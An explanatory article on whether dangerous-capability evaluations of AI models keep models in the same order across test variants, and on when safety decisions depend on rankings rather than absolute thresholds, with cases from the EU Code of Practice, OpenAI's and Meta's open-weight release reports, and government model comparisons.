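# Rank preservation as a validity test for dangerous-capability evaluations

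## What it means for a test to keep models in the same order

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that runs without human help. AI companies use them to assess risks before releasing a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators for this work.

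Many decisions based on dangerous-capability evaluations are comparisons. A company that has already judged one model safe to release may only need to know whether its next model is more capable, so the exact scores may matter less than the models' order. Rank preservation means that a set of models comes out in the same order on a test and on other versions of that test. Evaluators can check for it directly, and researchers who test search engines have for decades treated it as the main sign that a test is fit for comparing systems.

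In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno uses "dangerous capability" only for skills that reduce a real obstacle between some actor and some harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for a novice without centrifuges, and perhaps more for a state that already has them. Musheno also separates dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A model that obediently helps a criminal, for example, can be dangerous without being misaligned.

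### How a test produces a score

A score is the number that a test assigns to a model, usually the percentage of items the model gets right. The documentation for *Inspect*, an open-source toolkit for writing evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the items, which are questions or tasks, each with a target answer or grading guidance. A "solver" gets the model's answer to each item, either in a single call or over many turns in which the model uses tools. A "scorer" grades the answers by matching text or by having another model judge them.

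One of the worked examples is a capture-the-flag challenge, a common format for cyber tests. The model works on an isolated computer where the test's designers have hidden a short piece of text, the flag. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act. In this test, the scaffold sends each of the model's commands to the computer and returns the output until the model submits an answer. The model has up to three attempts and passes the item if a submission contains the flag.

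Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, more tools, a larger computing budget or extra training. Weak elicitation can hide abilities that a model has, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member government network. The document adds that when models are compared, grading should always be the same for all of them, but identical prompts are not always fair, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

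A score describes a model together with a set of items, a scaffold, a degree of elicitation and a grading rule, so it can change even when the model does not. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmark scores in general mix the capability of interest with accidental features of the test environment, and that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) notes that faulty items and irrelevant details of wording can affect results in this way.

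Evaluators can find out how much these details matter by changing them and testing again. A variant is another version of a test, meant to measure the same capability but with different items, a different format or a different way of running it. The panel is the set of models whose order evaluators compare across the versions. A flip is a pair of models that finish in one order on one version and in the reverse order on another.

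Two terms from measurement theory help in interpreting the results. Reliability is how consistently a result would repeat with new items, runs or conditions of the same kind. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score or an order. A bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable. Its readings are poor evidence of what a person weighs but good evidence of whether that person has gained weight since last month. The same readings can therefore support one conclusion and not another, so validity has to be judged separately for each conclusion.

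Consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments by the US standards agency NIST that closed in March 2026. NIST has since used results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can put more precise bounds on the uncertainty of measured performance. Narrower bounds help with reliability but not with validity, because a test can precisely measure the wrong thing.

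### Six invented models

In this invented example, an evaluator runs a cyber test on six models. The evaluator later worries that the tasks have leaked onto the internet, so they build a new version with fresh tasks of the same kind and run it on the same six models.

| Model (invented) | Original version | Rebuilt version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 66% | −16 |
| B | 74% | 61% | −13 |
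| C | 71% | 63% | −8 |
| D | 58% | 44% | −14 |
| E | 40% | 29% | −11 |
| F | 22% | 15% | −7 |
| Mean | about 58% | about 46% | about −12 |

Every model scores lower on the rebuilt version, but the order barely changes. Six models make fifteen pairs, and fourteen of those pairs are in the same order on both versions. The exception is B and C, which were only three points apart on the original.

Now suppose that the company's safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 70 percent or more. On the original version, A, B and C reach that threshold. On the rebuilt version, the models stay in almost the same order, but the highest score is 66 percent, so none of them would need the extra safeguards.

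The table doesn't show which version is right. The original scores may be too high because the models had seen the leaked tasks in training, or the rebuilt scores may be too low because some of the new tasks are broken and no model could solve them. Someone who only wants to know whether D is worse at hacking than A can use either version, since both put the two models in the same order, but someone deciding on safeguards for A needs to know which version is right.

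Lowering the threshold to 60 percent on the rebuilt version would restore the original verdicts, with the same three models above it, but so would lowering it to 50 percent. To choose 60, the evaluator would need a reason to think that it indicates the same degree of danger on the new tasks as 70 did on the old ones, and the order of the models doesn't provide one.

### Two criteria for a good test

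The example separates two standards that are easy to confuse. Absolute accuracy means that a score equals the level it is meant to report. If a score of 74 percent is meant to report the share of realistic intrusion tasks of a certain kind that a model would complete with full elicitation, the score is accurate when the model would complete 74 percent of them. Rank preservation means that the models in the panel finish in the same order on a test and on its variants.

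Let *t* be a model's true level, *s* its score on the test and *v* its score on a variant. Absolute accuracy requires that *s* = *t* for every model, in practice within some stated margin. Rank preservation requires, for every pair of models in the panel, that one has the higher *s* exactly when it has the higher *v*. Rank preservation is much easier to check because it does not involve *t*. An evaluator needs only two sets of scores, whereas absolute accuracy requires some independent knowledge of what the models can do. Leaving out *t* also limits the check, since two versions of a test can give the same wrong order.

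A test can preserve order without being accurate. If every score on the rebuilt version were half the original, the models would stay in the same order, but at least one version would badly mismeasure their capability level. The order would also stay the same if the gaps between scores grew or shrank unevenly, as long as higher scores stayed higher.

Two accurate versions of a test can still rank models differently. If both measured the same true level without error, their orders would have to match, but real scores have a margin of error. Suppose that B's true level is 73 and C's is 72, and that both versions are accurate to within two points. One version may score B at 74 and C at 71, and the other may score B at 72 and C at 73. All four scores are within two points of the true levels, but the order has flipped. The order can also change because the original test is accurate and the variant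 is faulty, in which case the change is evidence against only the variant.

Which criterion matters depends on whether a decision turns on a model's standing against other models or on its level against a fixed mark.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, faced the same problem long before there were language models to test. They compare search systems on test collections, each made up of a fixed set of documents, a set of search topics, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. A system scores well if it places the relevant documents near the top of its results.

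People disagree about which documents are relevant. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, describes the first such test on record, from the early 1950s. Two rival groups indexed the same 15,000 documents, ran the same 98 requests and judged the results separately. One group found 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but the two sets were largely different. Even after each group had reviewed the other's choices, they agreed on only 31 percent, and the test collapsed. Later researchers mostly avoided the problem by using a single judge for each topic. This made the scores tidier, but they still depended on who the judge was. As late as 1996, Harter complained in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* that the effects of such disagreements on measured performance were almost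 completely unstudied.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, tests whether retrieval systems keep the same order when different people judge which documents are relevant (Voorhees 1998; fuller journal version, Voorhees 2000). Voorhees used data from TREC, a yearly exercise in which research groups run their systems on a shared collection. For nearly fifty topics, two extra assessors independently re-judged a sample of the documents the original assessor had marked. The assessors' sets of relevant documents overlapped by about 30 percent on average. Voorhees scored 33 systems against different combinations of these judgments and compared the resulting orders. In a second study, she did the same for 74 systems with judgments from a separate institution, where the overlap was 33 percent.

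The systems' scores moved with the assessor, and their order mostly did not. Voorhees measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered oppositely, which is 1 for identical orders and comes to 0.87 for the six invented models. A slide from her work, NIST's *Consistency*, gives a mean of 0.938. She drew a strong conclusion about what test collections are for. In her lecture slides, Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, calls a collection reliable if it predicts the relative worth of different approaches, and dismisses the absolute score as not meaningful. (In the vocabulary used above, that is a claim about validity for comparisons.)

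The finding has limits. Saracevic could find only seven experiments on the question and noted several exceptions. Systems did swap places, though rarely. Their order on a single topic could differ greatly from their average order. In a later study by Voorhees, the order changed when only highly relevant documents counted. The stability she found holds for averages over many items, so it gives little assurance to someone whose decision rests on a handful of the hardest ones.

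In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on a popular collection from 2019. Their assessors agreed with the original ones even less than Voorhees's had, and scores generally fell, but the systems stayed in nearly the same order, with a tau of about 0.9. However, newer systems built on large language models, or trained on the output of such models, changed rank far more than the rest, often downward. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning against one set of judgments had fitted some systems to the opinions of particular assessors. An overall tau of 0.9 can hide these changes, because most of the pairs it counts involve systems whose rank stayed the same.

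Researchers have since applied the criterion to language models. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 machine-learning workshop paper, Paul argues that ranking methods requires only reliability, while making a claim about capability requires validity. In Paul's data, tau stayed above 0.9 across some 265,000 paraphrased questions. The order also stayed the same between two versions of a software-engineering benchmark, although the score fell from 93.9 to 77.8 percent.

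Other results are less reassuring. *BenchBench* (2026), which checks machine-written tests against an established ranking of models, and *BenchBrowser* (2026), which compares rankings on a benchmark with rankings on examples retrieved for the same use, both found that agreement varied sharply from case to case. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the closest real counterpart to the invented example, found weaker agreement than in that example. It compared two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, that both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify attackers. On the same ten models, tau was 0.29 for the vulnerability task and 0.24 for the attacker task, so, ties aside, the two benchmarks ranked more than a third of the model pairs in opposite orders. The benchmarks differ in how they extract an answer from a model's text, treat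 alternative names for the same attacker, and award points, so some of the disagreement may come from the grading rather than the models.

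## Deciding whether the decision is relative or absolute

A decision is relative if it depends on how a model compares with other models, and absolute if it depends on how the model compares with a fixed threshold. Safety policies rarely use these labels, and a single policy can contain both kinds of rule, so an evaluator has to work out which kind applies before deciding which properties of the test to check.

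### A way to classify a rule

A decision rule can be written as a procedure that takes in scores and gives a verdict. The rule is purely relative if its verdict stays the same whenever all the scores are passed through the same increasing function, meaning any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher and equal scores equal. Halving the scores is one example, and so is squaring them if none are negative. The rescaling applies to the scores of everyone who took the test, including any human experts, but not to numbers in the rule itself, such as a pass mark. In symbols, a rule *D* is purely relative if *D*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = *D*(*f*(*s*₁), …, *f*(*s*ₙ)) for every set of scores and every increasing *f*.

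This test is useful because of its link to rank preservation. If two versions of an evaluation rank a panel of models in the same order, ties included, then some increasing function converts one version's scores into the other's. A purely relative rule must therefore give the same verdict on both versions, however much the scores differ. For any other rule, at least one increasing rescaling changes the verdict, so a variant could keep every model in order and still reverse the decision.

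In the example of the six invented models, the rule that a model needs extra safeguards at 70 percent is not purely relative, because if every score were halved, none of the six would need them. A purely relative rule would be to skip further testing for any model that scores no higher than C, which the company has already judged safe. Under that rule, D, E and F skip further testing on both versions of the test, and only B's outcome changes, because B and C swapped places.

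Now suppose the company skips further testing for any model that scores no more than three points above C. A scores eleven points above C on the original version, so the company tests it further. On the rebuilt version, A scores 66 percent and C scores 63, so the company skips further testing of A, even though A scores higher than C on both versions. A margin in points makes the rule depend on the size of the gaps between models, and a variant can change those gaps without changing the order.

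### The EU Code's safe reference models

European regulation already includes a rule of this kind. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the Code must normally complete a full risk assessment of each model before release. Appendix 2 requires less assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that qualifies as a safe reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can reuse that work for Sonnet, provided that it applies similar safeguards.

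The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could be a safe reference for cyberattacks and not for biological weapons. To qualify, a reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It came onto the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another developer's model, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
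3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets an older model become a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. In that case, the third condition is the main protection against a reference that was never safe.

The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Third, no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, may point to a material increase in risk.

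Without its margin, the benchmark condition is purely relative. It is also stricter than a comparison of averages, because a model that gains on one benchmark cannot make up for it by losing on another. Taken literally, however, it would be almost impossible to satisfy. If a new model were exactly as capable as its reference, and chance alone decided which scored higher on each of ten independent benchmarks, with no ties, the new model would have a one in 1,024 chance of scoring lower on all ten. The exemption therefore needs some allowance for error to be useful.

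The Code also makes an allowance in the opposite direction and requires companies to account for uncertainty, from measurement error or missing information about the reference, through "a sufficiently wide safety margin". If two models each score 60 percent on a benchmark of 200 questions and their errors are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them is about plus or minus ten points. The new model could therefore be considerably more capable than the reference despite the tie. A careful company would want more questions, or a new model that scores clearly below the reference.

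The Code gives no figure for either margin. It also lets companies ignore minor increases in capability that bring no material increase in risk. To apply that clause, a company has to know what a given increase would let someone do, which it cannot learn from the order of the models.

A company whose model qualifies does not have to:

- bring in independent external evaluators before release
- give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release
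- publish a summary of its report on the model
- send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk that the company has identified

The company still has to submit a report before release and justify its use of the comparison. But the exemption removes the outside evaluators, who are among the people most likely to notice if the comparison is mistaken.

A separate clause exempts a model from the Code's security requirements if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The reason is presumably that thieves gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. On any one test, this rule is purely relative, but the threshold rises with each stronger open-weight release, which extends the exemption to more capable models.

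### Whether small increases can add up

A rule that tolerates small increases could permit a large one in stages. Suppose each release scores one point higher than the last, and the company ignores the increase and uses the new model as the reference for the next. After ten releases, the newest model is ten points above the only one anyone fully assessed, although each comparison showed an increase of only one point.

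The first condition on reference models in the European Commission's text is the main obstacle to this. A model released after the Code can become a reference only if it has itself completed the full assessment, which includes an absolute judgement about whether its risks are acceptable. Resembling an existing reference is not enough. Every comparison is therefore with a fully assessed model or one that predates the Code, and the allowance for small increases applies only once.

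The wording leaves some room for a company to argue that a model which used the exemption from external evaluation has still completed the full assessment, since the exemption is part of the rules for that assessment. But under another clause, if a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find a new reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. This implies that a model with skipped parts has not completed the full assessment. The clause also limits how long a company can rely on a reference that turns out to be unsafe, though six months is a long time for a model that is already in use.

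The other conditions also limit accumulation, but they depend on what the company knows. A reference fails if there are reasonable grounds to doubt its safety, and a new model fails if a known difference could materially increase the risk. Neither condition helps if the benchmarks are too crude to detect the change and nobody has looked further.

### Releases justified by models already available

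Developers of open-weight models have used comparisons to justify release, because they cannot withdraw a model after people download it and they want to know what it would add to the models already in circulation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses both an absolute and a relative question about the larger of the two models. The absolute question was whether attackers could train the model further to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The relative question was whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

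To answer both questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, as an attacker might. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges. They compared the results with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

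The comparison with o3 shows how a relative result can settle an absolute question. If gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and o3 is below the High threshold, then gpt-oss is below it too. A model that beats o3 could be on either side of the threshold, so the comparison would not settle the question for that model. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3. On simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they received hints, so those tests could not rank them, although the zeros were evidence that the models lacked important skills.

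The biology results were closer. The retrained model scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on the other internal tests. The two models were about equal on average on four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. These results support "not much more capable than o3" better than "no more capable", so the conclusion also depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold.

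On the relative question, Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The exception was a test of troubleshooting with unpublished laboratory protocols, where gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant amount. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. This rule is not purely relative, because the order of the models can show that gpt-oss is ahead on a test, but somebody has to decide whether the lead is large enough to count as a significant advance.

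The team had the resources to retrain only its own model, gpt-oss, so the comparison was unequal. This inequality is the safer kind for a developer checking whether a new model is more dangerous than existing ones, because it raises only the new model's score. If a rival still scores higher, it is probably more capable. Extra effort on the rivals alone would have made gpt-oss look safer than it was.

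Meta later used gpt-oss-120b as a reference for a release of its own. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code, with three open models. The company had already published the same conclusion in the model's technical report, *CWM* (2025): release was unlikely to increase cyber, chemical or biological risks meaningfully beyond what existing open models made possible. These are some of the scores, in percent:

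| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cyber knowledge | 63.6 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Public hacking challenges | 25.0 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Private exploit-writing tasks | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 40.7 | 25.7 | 27.3 |

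On every test in the table, at least one of the three other models scored higher than Code World Model, but none of them matched or beat it on all five tests. The choice of reference would therefore matter a great deal under the EU Code, which compares a new model with a single reference. Code World Model beat gpt-oss-120b only on cyber knowledge, by 2.2 points with overlapping confidence intervals. It beat Qwen3-Coder by 5.2 points on laboratory protocols, where the intervals do not overlap.

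A developer could compare a new model with the best available model on each test, because an attacker can already download these models and use whichever is best for each task. But a single model with several skills may be more useful than separate models with one skill each, especially for an attack that needs those skills in sequence. Either choice is defensible, but the developer should decide whether to use this comparison before seeing the scores.

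Meta also concluded that the model was within the "moderate" risk level of its own safety framework. This is an absolute claim, and a comparison with other models supports it only if those models are also at moderate risk. Some of the evidence was more direct. For example, none of the four models took over any of ten practice machines, while the framework's cyber scenarios involve compromising a well-protected corporate network or finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software. This evidence is also limited, because Meta gave the models only basic tools and did not retrain them as an attacker might.

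Each developer in this sequence measured its model against whatever was already public, and gpt-oss became part of the baseline within months of its release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities up to High or beyond even if no single release makes a clear jump. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. The EU Code's limits on reference models address this problem within one company's releases, but voluntary comparisons with the open frontier have no such limits.

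### Government comparisons of laboratories

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST (CAISI, written CAISSI by November 2026) publishes comparisons of Chinese and American models. Governments can use these comparisons to see how far apart the leading developers are, but the comparisons do not determine whether a company may release a model.

CAISI often expresses the gap in time. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July, found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months before it, and similar in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months before it. Matching a model to an older one is close to purely relative, since rescaling the scores would not change which older models score just above and just below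 the newer one.

CAISI's charts combine results from many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a reader who uses these scores needs the gaps between models to be right as well as their order.

How benchmarks are combined can also determine which model comes first. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 led by 70.5 to 65.6. Mythos Preview has the higher simple average, 61.4 against 55.6, but an increasing function that raised 70.5 to 83 and left the lower scores unchanged would put GPT-5.5 ahead. Which model has the higher average is therefore not a purely relative question, although it sounds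 like one. But GLM-5.2 came last of the four fully tested models on both benchmarks, so no weighting of the two would change its place.

The comparison of Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that month, which CAISI carried out with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), contains findings of both kinds. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these averages from a simulated attack on a corporate network and from ExploitBench:

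| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model could run its own code on the target, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 76.2 percent, on average, for the leading US models. With a gap this large, the order would probably survive most reasonable changes to the test. The scores are less stable. The joint assessment puts GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4 percent about two weeks earlier. The difference is too small to affect GLM-5.2's place behind Kimi K3, but it could determine whether GLM-5.2 crosses a threshold set between the two figures.

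UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. This finding is absolute, so it matters just as much if every American model does better. A reader interested only in the gap between countries could miss it.

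### Thresholds and human baselines

Company safety frameworks mostly use absolute rules for their central decisions. Wallace and colleagues quote the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, under which a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tied stronger protections to written capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Companies revise these documents often, so an evaluator should classify the wording in force on the day of the decision.

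These thresholds are defined by capabilities, so to apply one, a company has to find the test score that corresponds to the capability in the definition. It can't get that score from the order of the models. The same is true of thresholds on other scales, such as proposed limits on pretraining loss (the error a model makes in predicting text during its initial training). However, an absolute rule only requires scores to be accurate enough near the threshold to put the model on the correct side. If the threshold is 70 percent, a test that reports 20 percent for a model whose true level is 30 percent still leads to the right decision.

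Sometimes a test only has to be reliable when a model does poorly. Wallace and colleagues point out that a good result on their simulated networks would not prove that a model had reached High in cybersecurity, while a poor result is strong evidence that it lacks skills it would need to reach that level. Such a test can rule out a capability only if the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

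The European Commission's Code requires absolute rules alongside its exemptions. For each of the main risks, a company must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for the possibility that its tests underestimate the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025 version), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, illustrates how a company might define such a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

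METR's rule is absolute because both the success rate and the eight hours are fixed, but the hours refer to how long human experts take on the tasks. Unlike a percentage score, this threshold can therefore carry over to new tasks, as long as somebody measures how long experts take on them.

Other rules compare a model's score directly with that of human experts. Such a rule is relative if the experts and the model answered the same questions. For its troubleshooting test, OpenAI's team had twelve experts with PhDs answer the same 52 questions as the models and used the 80th percentile of their scores as a marker. Comparing a model with that marker is purely relative, because the experts serve as additional members of the panel. If the company replaced the questions but kept the old expert score, the rule would become absolute, and an easier set of questions could then raise a model's score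 above the marker without any change in its ability.

Comparing a model with human experts instead of other models can also reverse the decision. In Meta's virology results, Code World Model scored 23.8 percent, the lowest of the four models but above the human experts' 22.0 percent. On this test, a rule against releasing anything more capable than existing open models would allow the release, while a rule against releasing anything above expert level would block it or at least require a more precise measurement, since the model's confidence interval extends about six points either side of its score.

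The table below lists what each kind of rule needs from a test. All the relative rules also require the reference to be safe. If it isn't, even a correct comparison will carry the error over to the new model.

| Rule | Purely relative? | What the test has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The new model scores no higher than the reference on any benchmark | Yes | The order of the two models on each benchmark |
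| The new model scores no more than a set margin above the reference | No | The order, the size of the gap and the uncertainty in it |
| The new model does not significantly advance the open frontier | No | The order against the best open models, and how much harm a given lead could add |
| The new model has a lower average than the reference across several benchmarks | No | The order, and the relative size of gaps on different benchmarks |
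| The model scores below experts who took the same version | Yes | The order of the model and the experts |
| The model scores below an expert result from an earlier version | No | The difficulty of the new version compared with the old one |
| The model is below a written capability threshold | No | Which score corresponds to the threshold, and which side of it the model is on |

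## Choosing the variants and the models to compare

A purely relative rule gives the same verdict on two versions of a test if both put the models in the same order. To check whether they do, an evaluator has to choose which variants to try and which models to run on them. Both choices affect how easy the check is to pass. Almost any test will keep its order if the variant changes only a few words and the models range from very weak to very strong.

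The table lists six kinds of variant, starting with those closest to the original test.

| Variant | What a preserved order supports | What a flip may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | The order doesn't depend on the exact wording | One model memorised the wording, or the two models are too close to separate |
| New items written to the same recipe | The order doesn't depend on these particular items | One model saw the original items in training, or the new items cover a different mix of skills |
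| Changed answer format | The order doesn't come from skill at one format | One model is better at guessing from the answer options, or worse at following the new instructions |
| Translation | The order holds in both languages | One model is weaker in the second language, or the translation is faulty |
| Harder successor test | The order extends to more difficult tasks | Easy tasks hid a real difference, or the new test is so hard that scores near zero are mostly luck |
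| Practical tasks in place of questions | Questions can stand in for the tasks when comparing these models | One model knows more than it can put into practice, or handles the tools badly |

If the models' order stays the same on a variant, the result supports a broader conclusion the more that variant differs from the original. But a change in order on a distant variant is harder to explain, because more has changed at once. It therefore helps to include at least one close variant and one distant one. If the order stays the same after rewording but changes on practical tasks, the wording is probably not the cause.

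### Reworded items

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six common benchmarks. The answer options and their order stayed the same. They compared the scores of 34 models on the original questions and on the paraphrases. Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 models scored lower, five about the same and one higher. But the models' ranking hardly changed, with tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

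This is good evidence that rewording rarely reverses a large difference between models, but weaker evidence about small differences, because the models varied so widely in accuracy. Their averages on the original questions ranged from 24 percent, about chance level, to 87 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs were more than ten points apart, so a modest drop could not have reversed them. Among the five best models, each was only about a point from the next, and the overall tau is little evidence of whether their order held. The paraphrased versions also kept some original questions, because the wording of each question was drawn at random from the original and its five paraphrases.

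Individual answers were much less stable than the models' ranking. On average, models gave more than one answer to between 15 and 30 percent of the questions when the wording changed. As in Voorhees's experiments with search engines, the ranking is stable because it rests on averages over many items.

Evaluators can also reword the instructions that come with an item. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, 15 models summarised EU legal texts under three prompts. The mean tau between the prompts' rankings was 0.68. The models that changed places were mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close together, while the top and bottom groups stayed apart. More specific prompts raised scores for all models. *MÖVE* recommends reading such rankings as broad tiers, which would be enough for a company whose new model is a full tier below its reference model.

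### New items written to the same recipe

Writing new items is a stronger check because a model can't have memorised them. The best-known example in image recognition involves ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning systems to do well on it, and many suspected that some of the gains weren't real. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems stayed in almost the same order.

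Recht and colleagues also measured how much the scores depended on the way the photographs were selected. They made three versions of the new test, which differed in how readily human annotators had agreed that a photograph showed the labelled object. Average accuracy ranged from about 12 points below that on the original test to about two points above it. No one could say which version gave the true accuracy, but the choice of version hardly affected how the systems ranked.

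Language models are more exposed to leaked test items because they train on text from across the internet. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems in the style of the popular mathematics benchmark GSM8k. Some models lost up to eight points on the new problems, while many of the leading ones lost little or nothing. Models more likely to generate the original problems word for word tended to lose more. This pattern is more worrying for a ranking than ImageNetV2's, where every system lost a similar amount, because a model that loses eight points will fall behind one that loses none if its lead was less than eight points.

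ImageNot, from Salaudeen and Hardt's 2024 paper of the same name, differs more from ImageNet. It is the same size but has different categories and much noisier images. The main designs developed for ImageNet over the years ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot. However, Salaudeen and Hardt retrained each design on the new images before testing it. Their result therefore concerns methods for building an image recogniser, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation compares finished models, each with its own training data.

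No published study appears to have rebuilt any of the main biological and chemical tests using the same method and compared how a panel of models ranks on both versions. The nearest case in cybersecurity is the comparison of CTI-Bench with AthenaBench, but these tests also differ in their grading methods.

An evaluator who can't afford expert question-writers could have a language model write the new items, but the items might favour models from the same family as the one that wrote them. *BenchBench* found these effects to be measurable but usually modest. They could still matter when two models have similar scores, so it would be safer to use a model from a developer with no models in the panel to write the items.

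### Changed answer format and translation

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but a model can score points on them without the knowledge they are supposed to measure. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could contribute to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest of the four options is the right answer to 42 percent of WMDP's biology questions, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. One small model answered 172 of these questions correctly in all 24 possible orderings of the options. It still answered 39 of the 172 correctly in every ordering when the researchers showed it only the options.

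*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a version that is harder to exploit. The researchers gave three models the answer options without the questions to find items with a shortcut, then removed those items, leaving 868 of the original 1,273 biology questions. They compared scores on the removed and remaining questions for one model with different safeguards. No one seems to have published a comparison of how the full and reduced sets rank a panel of rival models.

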